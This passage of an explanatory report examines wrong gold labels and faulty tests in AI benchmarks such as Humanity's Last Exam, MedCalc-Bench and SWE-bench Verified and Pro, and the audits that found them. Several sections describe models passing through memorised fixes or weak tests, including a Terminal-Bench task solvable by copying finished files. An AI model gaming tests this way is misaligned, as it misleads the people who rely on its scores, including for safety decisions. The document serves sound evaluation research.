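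Rankings are much less reliable when errors favour or penalise a particular model. On GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before Truong and colleagues revised the benchmark and second from the top afterwards. Most of the faults they found there were in the grading, so DeepSeek-R1 probably wrote correct answers in a format the grader rejected.

Label errors can also raise a model's score. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the gold labels they had flagged, compared with 38% for similar models. On a benchmark where 5% of labels are wrong, that difference would add two points to its score. The model may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its makers may have tuned it too closely to them, but its answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

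So the reply holds up fairly well for large gaps between models, but poorly for the one- or two-point gaps that often separate the top models. It also doesn't make the scores themselves accurate. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) corrected the labels in several language datasets, and the models' measured performance rose substantially because many answers that had been marked wrong were right.

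### Wrong answers in training

Label errors can also affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to improve a model's reasoning, the model attempts each problem several times and a program compares the attempts with the gold answer. Training then makes the attempts that match more likely. Some earlier studies had reported that the method works nearly as well when every gold answer is wrong.

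Zhu and Kang rechecked a random sample of 20 "100% incorrect" answers from one of those studies and found that eight were correct. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and for others the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different format. "Incorrect" was itself a verification label based on a weak check. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro to find the correct answers and removed 16.4% of the data. People then inspected 100 of the AI judge's decisions and found no mistakes, which puts its error rate at no more than about 3%.

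A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on mathematics tests than the same model trained on correct ones, and about as well as a model rewarded merely for putting its answer in a box. With 10% of the answers wrong, the model scored 1.5 points lower. With half of them wrong, five training methods, some designed for noisy data, did not reliably recover the lost points.

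In the most realistic experiment, which used the 600 BIRD examples, five larger models trained on the original version were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected version. The errors in the original were ordinary human mistakes, though BIRD has far more of them than most datasets.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reported more reassuring results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write code and introduced errors into its rewards. With up to 20% errors, the model ended within one point of a model trained on clean rewards, and with 30%, within about two. They caution that the true losses could be larger.

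The two results are closer than their titles suggest, since both found only small losses at low error rates. The type of error probably matters too. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors throughout training, so a later correct reward could offset a wrong one, whereas a wrong gold answer rewards the same mistake every time. In Zhu and Kang's main experiment, the wrong answers also came from the model being trained, which made them especially easy for it to learn. Label errors in real datasets also stay the same throughout training, so the BIRD result is the better guide to their effect.

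### Errors that models share

Every audit in this section that uses models to choose suspect labels looks for errors where the models agree with one another and disagree with the gold label. This method can go wrong in two ways.

The models may all be mistaken. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with wrong options designed to look plausible. Land and Bikel found six GPQA questions on which stronger models were more likely to choose the same "wrong" option. They counted the experts' answers as correct, but acknowledge that no one can tell a good trap from a bad gold label using the models' answers alone. Asking another strong model doesn't help much, because it may fall for the same trap. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the list of suspect questions, but that doesn't rule out a bias that all the models share.

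Second, the models may agree with a wrong label, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty sources or from the benchmark itself, and then the error never looks suspicious. By GPT-5.4's judgment, about 3% of the questions that Land and Bikel's method did not flag were mislabelled or subjective. That comes to around 550 questions, compared with about 700 among the flagged ones. The method therefore missed roughly four in ten of the problems that GPT-5.4 could detect. It is unknown how many more GPT-5.4 missed.

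The best remedy is still for people to check a random sample of the items no program flagged. Doing so in ImageNet raised the estimated rate of label problems from 6% to 20%.

### What happens to the labels afterwards

An audit doesn't change the gold label in the copies people already use, and new benchmarks often inherit the old mistakes. One physics problem asks how far prey dropped by a hawk travels before it hits the ground. The original answer was 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a multiple-choice question with 198.7 metres as the gold label and the right answer listed among the wrong options. JudgeBench, which tests AI judges, then copied the error. One question in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The gold label is 150, and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options.

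Some maintainers, including those of Terminal-Bench 2, have made corrections, but they act voluntarily. Sanmi Koyejo, who worked on the "fantastic bugs" research, told Stanford HAI that benchmark developers' reactions had been "mixed". Most agreed that measurements should be more reliable, but many were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

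## Answers approved by experts: Humanity's Last Exam and MedCalc-Bench

A benchmark written and reviewed by specialists ought to have fewer wrong gold labels than one labelled by crowd workers. The best-known benchmark of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, and reviewers with graduate degrees approved the questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) write in *Humanity's Last Exam* that every question has a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". The reviewers did not have to confirm each answer, although a reader would probably take this description to mean that a second expert had done so.

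### How a question entered the exam

Contributors submitted each question with its answer and a rationale for the solution. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

Before submission, several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, tried each question, and another model compared their answers with the contributor's. Every model had to fail a short-answer question, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since a correct answer could be a guess. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this screen and went to human reviewers. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper that the two organisations and the contributors published in *Nature*, reviewers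 and organisers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates and then to the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

In the first round of review, one to three people scored each question and suggested improvements. They were told to check that the answer made sense as a possible response, but that "if it would take more than 5 minutes to solve, that is okay". A whole review was supposed to take three to five minutes. In the second round, organisers and selected reviewers picked the best questions. The scoring guides for both rounds deal mainly with difficulty, originality and wording. Neither guide has a score for a confirmed answer, though first-round reviewers could choose "unsure" if they doubted the answer.

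Phan and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers were not expected to verify a rationale fully if that would take more than five minutes. In the *Nature* version, they omit the time limit and say only that reviewers were not expected to verify the full accuracy of each rationale. The difference is small for graduate-level questions, because few can be solved in five minutes.

### Why the screen collects wrong answers

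The screen kept questions on which the models disagreed with the contributor. That happens when a question is too hard for the models, but also when the contributor's answer is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contributors submit 1,000 questions and 5% have a wrong gold label. The models fail 10% of the sound questions and practically all of the wrongly labelled ones:

| | Submitted | Models fail, so the question survives |
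|---|---|---|
| Correct gold label | 950 | 95 |
| Wrong gold label | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 145 |

Of the 145 questions that passed the screen, 50 (34%) have a wrong gold label. The contributors were right 95% of the time, but the screen removed most of the correctly labeled questions and none of the incorrectly labeled ones.

In general, if a share *w* of submissions is wrongly labelled and models fail a share *f* of the sound ones, then

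share of survivors with a wrong label = *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *f*)

The share is only about 10% if the models fail half of the sound questions, but 72% if they fail 2%. So the same screen works worse as models improve, unless contributors write harder questions or make fewer mistakes.

For Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of attempts passed the screen. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answers and all of those passed, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. This estimate is rough because the 5% is still invented and a contributor could make several attempts at one question. Reviewers also rejected most of the 13,000, but they could remove the wrong answers only if they recognised them, which is hard to do in five minutes.

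### The chemistry and biology audit

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in the exam while testing an agent on it. It then examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29% had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research (95% interval: ±3.7 percentage points). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis.

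One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The gold label was oganesson. People have made only a handful of atoms of this element. FutureHouse objected that chemists predict it would be a solid, that some doubt it would behave as a noble gas, and that published tables of terrestrial gases omit it. Another question was how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The gold label was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately.

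A conflict with the literature doesn't always prove an answer wrong. The exam's answer to a question about what adult snakeflies eat is nectar. FutureHouse found no good source for this, but a hard-to-find paper may report it. If the interval reflects only sampling error, as is usual, it doesn't cover this kind of uncertainty.

The exam's organisers replied, similarly, that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. They also argued that an audit needs several reviewers and a chance for the question's author to respond, since one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disputed about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when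 they counted every question to which at least one reviewer objected.

The organisers estimate an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the whole public set, or about 385 questions. This estimate comes from the second of two audits, after they had used the first to find and fix common problems. Each audit covered 300 questions according to Phan and colleagues, but 200 according to the *Nature* version, which adds that the auditors were students from top American universities who solved the questions in full. If the sample was 200 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 21%. Some disputed questions are presumably ambiguous rather than wrong, so the rate of actual label errors may be lower.

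By any of these estimates, the exam's share of disputed answers is far higher than the median error rate of 6% that dataset authors report. The selection effect is a likely reason, since the contributors were better qualified than most annotators.

The organisers can remove bad questions. After the release, Scale AI announced a bug bounty for people who reported major errors, and the organisers checked each report, consulting the question's author where appropriate. They also plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. These measures help, but a wrong answer stays in the exam until somebody notices it and persuades the organisers.

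### HLE-Verified

A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba went through all 2,500 questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, describe two stages:

1. **Checking.** Outside experts judged the problem, answer and rationale separately. Several AI models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts weighed the results. A question passed only if both the problem and the answer seemed sound. This produced a "gold" set of 668 questions.
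2. **Repair.** For questions that looked fixable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and internal experts chose or combined them. This produced a revised set of 1,143 questions.

The other 689 questions went into an "uncertain" set, each with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to settle it.

More than 668 questions originally had correct answers, since many of the revisions fixed only the rationale, which doesn't affect scores, or formatting that obscured the problem's meaning. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the text-only questions before and after revision. "Changed questions" are those with a new problem statement or answer.

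| Model | All, before | All, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

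Overall scores rose by about 8 to 12 points. Comparing the gains on all questions with the gains on the changed questions suggests that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions were changed in a way that could affect scores. The ranking of the models stayed the same, except that one tie was broken. This fits the earlier finding that label errors usually don't change rankings when the gaps between models are large.

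After the revisions, every model did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. The selection effect would produce this result, because a question with a wrong gold label could pass the screen without being difficult. But there are other possible reasons. Models helped with the corrections, so some of the new answers may be the ones models tend to give, right or wrong. The uncertain questions probably also lower the overall scores, since some of their answers may still be wrong.

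The word "verified" is better supported here than in the original exam, because experts judged the answers themselves and each question comes with a record of its status, the errors found and the changes made. Still, the description of the method includes no agreement figure for the expert teams and no error rate for the finished set, so a user has to trust the final decisions of Alibaba's internal experts. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, but the revisions don't seem to have favoured them, as Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, less than most of the other models.

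One of the paper's example corrections is debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics processors calculate slightly different numbers in the two roles. HLE-Verified changed the answer to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. But if the contributor meant to ask about real hardware, the original answer was defensible and the correction made it worse. The published workflow has no step for asking the contributor which they meant.

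The name "HLE-Verified" is also too broad, because it refers to the full release of 2,500 questions, 28% of which the team could not verify. Anyone who wants only the verified questions has to leave out the uncertain set.

### MedCalc-Bench

Models that help write a dataset's answers can also introduce errors. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar et al., 2024) tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as one for bleeding risk. Its abstract describes the test set as more than 1,000 "manually reviewed" instances, which suggests that people confirmed the answers.

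Those answers came largely from language models. GPT-3.5 matched patient notes with suitable questions, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and a program calculated the score. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports mistakes at all three steps. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin and extracted a value that no living patient could have. The program for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one component twice. Another question asked for a correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

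Because physicians' time is expensive, Ye and colleagues used a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide which answers most needed physicians' attention. The model first reviewed all 1,047 test answers five times, along with the records of how they had been produced, and flagged an answer if at least four runs found a serious problem. This gave 279 likely errors, or 26.6%. A physician looked at seven of them and agreed with the model on all seven.

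Gemini then recalculated every score without being given the original answer. The five runs agreed well enough to give a new answer for 887 questions. For 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than the benchmark's 5% tolerance. Gemini classified the scores for another 66 questions as impossible to calculate from the notes. These 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set. This estimate is close to the earlier one, but both come from the same model, so the same mistakes could affect both.

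Finally, three physicians who co-wrote the study calculated the scores for 50 questions, with one physician per question. Their answers matched Gemini's on 37 questions and the original on 10. This is good evidence that the new answers are better where the two differ, but the 50 questions were not a random sample, since they came from those with the largest disagreements. If the original were wrong in 80% of all 286 disputed cases, as it was in these 50, the error rate would be about 22%. Ye and colleagues regard 27% as a minimum, because the 160 questions without a new answer are probably harder and may contain many more errors.

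Corrected answers raised the measured accuracy of four frontier models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Some of this gain may be artificial, since the models could make the same mistakes as Gemini and get credit for them.

To test the effect on training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of an eight-billion-parameter model, one on the original answers and one on Gemini's. Both started at 28% accuracy on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. Training on the original answers raised accuracy to 38.4%, and training on Gemini's raised it to 51.9%. Using the physicians' answers makes the test fair, but these 50 questions were the most disputed, so the choice of training answers matters most on them. On other medical tests, the copy trained on Gemini's answers was ahead by only about one point.

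Revised versions of MedCalc-Bench have since come out. Ye and colleagues audited the first version because it was still the standard one. When they tried to reproduce the scores in Anthropic's healthcare launch of January 2026, their results suggested that Anthropic had used that version too.

### Letting a challenger change the answer

In building Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers treated a model's disagreement with the gold label as a sign that the question was hard. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, propose treating it as a reason to check the label. Their protocol, called audit-then-score, works as follows:

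1. A model, the challenger, answers the benchmark's questions.
2. Where it disagrees with a gold label, it submits its own answer with evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor compares this case with the reasoning already on file and accepts the new answer if its case is stronger.
4. The benchmark's maintainers publish a new version with the accepted changes, and only then score the challenger.

Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to judge whether the scientific literature supported claims from long AI-written research reports in the specialists' own fields. Working alone, the specialists correctly judged 60.8% of the 143 claims whose answers the researchers already knew. They then audited the verdicts of three successively stronger AI agents, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Amazon's article on the work, *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, attributes the improvement to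 the easier task, since an auditor compares two concrete cases instead of judging a claim from scratch.

The improvement is large, but the test has two weaknesses. First, the specialists saw the same claims up to four times, and no comparison group took a second look without an AI agent. Second, the researchers had made 120 of the 143 known claims false by altering real sentences, whereas only 27% of the benchmark's ordinary test claims were unsupported. Someone who rejected every known claim would have scored 84%, so some of the gain could have come from the specialists becoming more suspicious.

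When a specialist was right and the agent was wrong, the specialist kept the right answer about five times out of six, so the specialists did not simply defer to the agents. The bigger problem was that both were wrong on 11% of the known claims, and the audit corrected none of these. If a challenger agrees with a wrong gold label, there is no dispute to audit, and the error remains until a better challenger disputes the label.

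The first round of labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time on the test set. The three audits took the rest, as the number of claims needing attention fell from 621 to 182. The whole benchmark of 944 claims took more than 400 expert-hours.

Of the benchmarks in this section, this benchmark ties its gold labels most closely to a check. The reasoning behind each label is published so that it can be challenged, and if a challenge succeeds, the label is replaced in the next version. But Huang and colleagues plan to have AI agents do most of the auditing, with experts checking periodically and whenever the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the verdicts. About 47 of the 944 answers could therefore change before the 5% limit triggers an expert review.

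## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Programming benchmarks usually run automated tests on the model's code rather than compare it with a single gold answer, because programmers can fix the same bug in many ways. A faulty test has the same effect as a wrong gold label.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task has three parts:

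- **The issue text** is a bug report or feature request that somebody posted about the project.
- **The repository** is the project's code as it stood just before the maintainers dealt with the issue.
- **The hidden tests** run after the model has submitted its code change, or patch. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others passed before and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

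A model solves the task only if every test passes. The tests come from the same pull request (a proposed set of code changes) as the human-written fix, known as the gold patch. Developers wrote them to check that fix, not every valid alternative.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue says that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion the model can't see. A model that responded sensibly to the issue would almost certainly fail the test.

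### The check behind "Verified"

To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Applicants had to pass a test on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled.

Three developers separately rated each task on whether the issue text was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. Both ratings ran from 0 to 3, with 2 and 3 meaning a serious problem. Developers could also report other major faults, such as tests that were easy to game.

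OpenAI used the most severe of each task's three ratings, so a single serious objection removed a task. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. Developers had flagged 38.3% for vague issue texts and 61.1% for unfair tests, many for both. OpenAI then picked 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many of the most time-consuming ones as possible and choosing the rest at random. It also published the ratings and the instructions.

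This check was much more thorough than most that dataset papers report. OpenAI knowingly threw out some good tasks to be more confident in the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Average scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

OpenAI described the 500 tasks as "verified to be non-problematic by our human annotators". Even a strict filter lets many flawed tasks through when flaws are common and hard to spot, although a reasonable reader of that description would expect very few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 300 tasks are flawed and each developer notices a given flaw half the time. Three developers working independently would all miss one flaw in eight, so 25 flawed tasks would survive alongside the 100 sound ones and make up a fifth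 of the "verified" set.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

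- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details of the solution that the issue text never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features that the issue text didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. It involves pyreverse, a program that comes with the Python code checker Pylint and draws diagrams of a codebase. The issue is a request for pyreverse to read type hints, which state what kind of value a variable should hold. The maintainers happened to write a new function called `get_annotation` in the gold patch, and the test file begins by importing that function by name.

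The issue text doesn't mention the name `get_annotation`. If a model solves the problem with a function of another name, or without a new function, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error, so the model fails before the tests check what its code does.

The tests for sympy-18199 are too wide. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the answer *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, with *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, both 0⁵ and *a* leave a remainder of 0, so 0 should be among the answers.

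In one task, the model sees only an issue about a missing zero. The maintainers fixed that bug in a pull request that also dealt with two other issues, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

### From 59.4% to 16.4%

The 59.4% is the share of flawed tasks among the 138 that gave o3 trouble, where flaws should be especially common, not the error rate of SWE-bench Verified as a whole. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

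OpenAI's 59.4% is the share of audited tasks that it found to be flawed. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a paper on detecting memorised answers, instead cites the audit as showing that test flaws caused 59.4% of "138 o3 failures". But a model can fail a flawed task because of its own mistake.

If the engineers' judgements are correct, 16.4% is a minimum for the whole benchmark, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. o3 regularly passed the tests for those tasks, so they can't be impossibly strict, but they may be too weak. The 2024 developers had no separate rating for weak tests and could report them only under other major faults.

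Later work suggests that weak tests are common. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on the patches from the top 30 submissions. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank. Some of the new tests may be too strict, so some of the rejected patches may be correct.

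Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier put the error rate much lower, between 5% and 10%, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions at the time had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gives about 10%.

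OpenAI's minimum is well above the top of that range. Part of the difference is that OpenAI examined 138 tasks, while Brand and Denain were mainly concerned with 85. But OpenAI's reviewers also found flaws at a higher rate. If 59.4% of the 85 unsolved tasks were invalid, those alone would make up 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers probably noticed more because each task had six or more engineers, backed by a second team. Brand and Denain meant to be strict, so a lenient standard is unlikely to explain the difference. The sample of 40 was also small, and its 14 invalid tasks are compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 52%.

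Brand and Denain cited the 2024 check as one of two main reasons for expecting the benchmark to have a low error rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also relied on the check in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), published two weeks after OpenAI's audit. Project maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR assumed they would reject every patch that failed. It called this assumption fairly reasonable, partly because people had screened the benchmark for tests that reject valid fixes, though it acknowledged that the screening was imperfect.

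### Memorised solutions

Models can also pass because they have memorized the fix. The projects are public and likely to be in training data, as OpenAI warned in 2024. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some gold patches. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue text didn't clearly specify, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it. Memorization can therefore hide a flawed test, because a model that has memorized the fix can meet the unstated requirements.

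### The label moves to SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, until better ones were ready. It gave memorisation as the main reason. Its probes found fewer and milder cases of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro, and no model recited a complete gold patch. OpenAI called SWE-bench Pro "not perfect" but did not report a similar audit of its tests.

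SWE-bench Pro came from Scale AI, which had helped create Humanity's Last Exam. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of these, 731 are public, 276 come from start-ups' private code, and 858 are held back to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public set. The tasks are much larger than the old ones, with gold patches averaging 107 lines across four files. According to the abstract, "All tasks are human-verified and augmented with sufficient context to ensure resolvability."

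Deng and colleagues did check their tasks, but they tried to repair vague ones, whereas OpenAI had thrown such tasks out in its 2024 check. People rewrote the issue texts, listed the requirements that the tests would check, and named the functions and classes that the tests expected. A list like that would have fixed pylint-4551. People also reviewed the tests and dropped any that were irrelevant to the task or too broad, while a program ran the gold patch several times to find tests with unstable results.

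With a limit on cost and steps, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks when it had the added requirements and function names, and 8.4% when it had just the issue text. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the tests rejecting valid solutions when the model lacks these details. Some of the gap may also arise because detailed requirements make the tasks easier.

Repairing a vague task is harder than rejecting it, because a reviewer can reject it after noticing one serious problem, while a writer who repairs it must find every hidden requirement and state each one correctly. The description of the test review gives neither the number of reviewers per task nor an error rate, but Deng and colleagues list as a limitation that a correct solution may fail the original tests.

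### The July 2026 audit

Five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI published an audit of its 731 public tasks. The best score on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed:

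1. **Agents with human supervision.** AI agents examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and search the repository, which helped them distinguish a truly missing requirement from one that a programmer could work out from nearby code. A researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
2. **Engineers.** Five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

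OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The faults were of four kinds: overly strict tests, instructions that left out a requirement, misleading instructions, and overly weak tests. The reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading instruction in a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The instructions, which people had added or revised to make the task fair, asked for a single space, but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

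The percentages for the two benchmarks have different denominators, so it helps to put them side by side:

| Audit | Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Judged flawed | Share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | Verified (500 tasks) | 40 | 14 | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified (500 tasks) | 138 | 82 | at least 16.4% |
| OpenAI, agents, July 2026 | Pro (731 public tasks) | 286 | 200 | 27.4% |
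| OpenAI, engineers, July 2026 | Pro (731 public tasks) | 286 | 249 | 34.1% |

SWE-bench Pro looks worse than SWE-bench Verified, but the comparison is rough because the July filter could flag any task, including ones that models pass too easily, while the February audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with.

A model can still pass a broken task. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 using the engineers' count of broken tasks. Weak tests, lucky guesses and memorised fixes could all have contributed.

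Other evaluators had already found problems with SWE-bench Pro. In May, Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged the patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-bench Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. DeepSWE's rates were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve had an interest in this result, and the judge may have made mistakes, but OpenAI's audit also found problems with SWE-bench Pro.

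*TestJack* (2026) classifies the instructions of 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%) as underspecified, meaning that they leave out a requirement that most models that passed the official tests also skipped. Since those models passed anyway, this kind of vagueness doesn't necessarily produce wrong scores.

### Scores in OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI used these benchmarks in its safety policy as well as for publicity. Its Preparedness Framework is its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a model needs. In 2024, OpenAI listed SWE-bench among several tests for the framework's "Medium" level of risk from models acting autonomously, and gave this as a reason for creating SWE-bench Verified.

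For this purpose, tests that reject correct work are especially worrying because they make a model look less capable than it is. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o scored twice as high on SWE-bench Verified as on the original SWE-bench. Weak tests and memorised answers make a model look more capable, and the errors may not cancel out. OpenAI acknowledged in July that flawed evaluations can distort safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to use, but it did not identify any decision that a wrong score had changed.

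### What failed attempts add to reading

The flaw in pylint-4551 was visible in 2024, since the function's name appears in the first lines of the tests but not in the issue. It's unclear why three developers let the task through, though plausibly the tests look reasonable to anyone who has the accepted fix in mind. To notice that a test is too narrow, a reviewer must think of another valid solution and work out whether it would pass.

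Failed attempts provide those other solutions. If a dozen different patches all fail because they lack the same function name, there is good reason to suspect the test. This is an inference, but it may explain why the later audits found so much more.

Failed attempts also become stronger evidence that a task is flawed as models improve, through the same selection effect as in Humanity's Last Exam. If 80 of 500 tasks are flawed and unsolvable, they make up 23% of the failures of a model that solves 35% of the sound tasks, but 66% for a model that solves 90% of them. A failure was weak evidence against a task in 2024, when GPT-4o solved a third of the benchmark, but by the time of o3 it was a good reason to look at the task more closely.

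The most direct evidence comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the public set. An AI agent first compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch, without running anything, and a person reviewed its findings. This flagged 161 tasks. Four combinations of models and tools then attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the model or the task caused each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first method missed.

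Studying the failed attempts revealed problems that reading had missed, but reading also flagged 146 tasks that the attempts didn't. A test that is too weak lets wrong solutions pass, so it leaves no failures to study. Auditors therefore need both methods. Wang and colleagues' auditing agent likewise found more major issues when it had recordings of attempts.

Other differences between the 2024 check and the later audits could also have contributed to the improvement. The February audit used at least six engineers per task instead of three, and concentrated on tasks that were already suspicious. Nobody has tested how much of the improvement came from the failed attempts.

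Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, shows that even long human review can miss flaws. Its makers put each task through about three hours of human review on average and had an AI agent try to cheat on it. An outside researcher later gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate how well the tests covered the task. The model rated 15 tasks low. The researcher dismissed two of these, lacked the expertise to judge three, and found real problems in about ten.

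In one task, the model had to recover lost changes from a project's history and merge them into the current version. The finished files were also in a folder the model could see, and the tests checked only the files' contents, so a model could pass by copying them without recovering or merging anything. This audit looked for weak tests but not overly strict ones, so its count isn't comparable with OpenAI's. It also relied mainly on reading by a model that didn't exist when the makers did their review.

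### What happened to the labels

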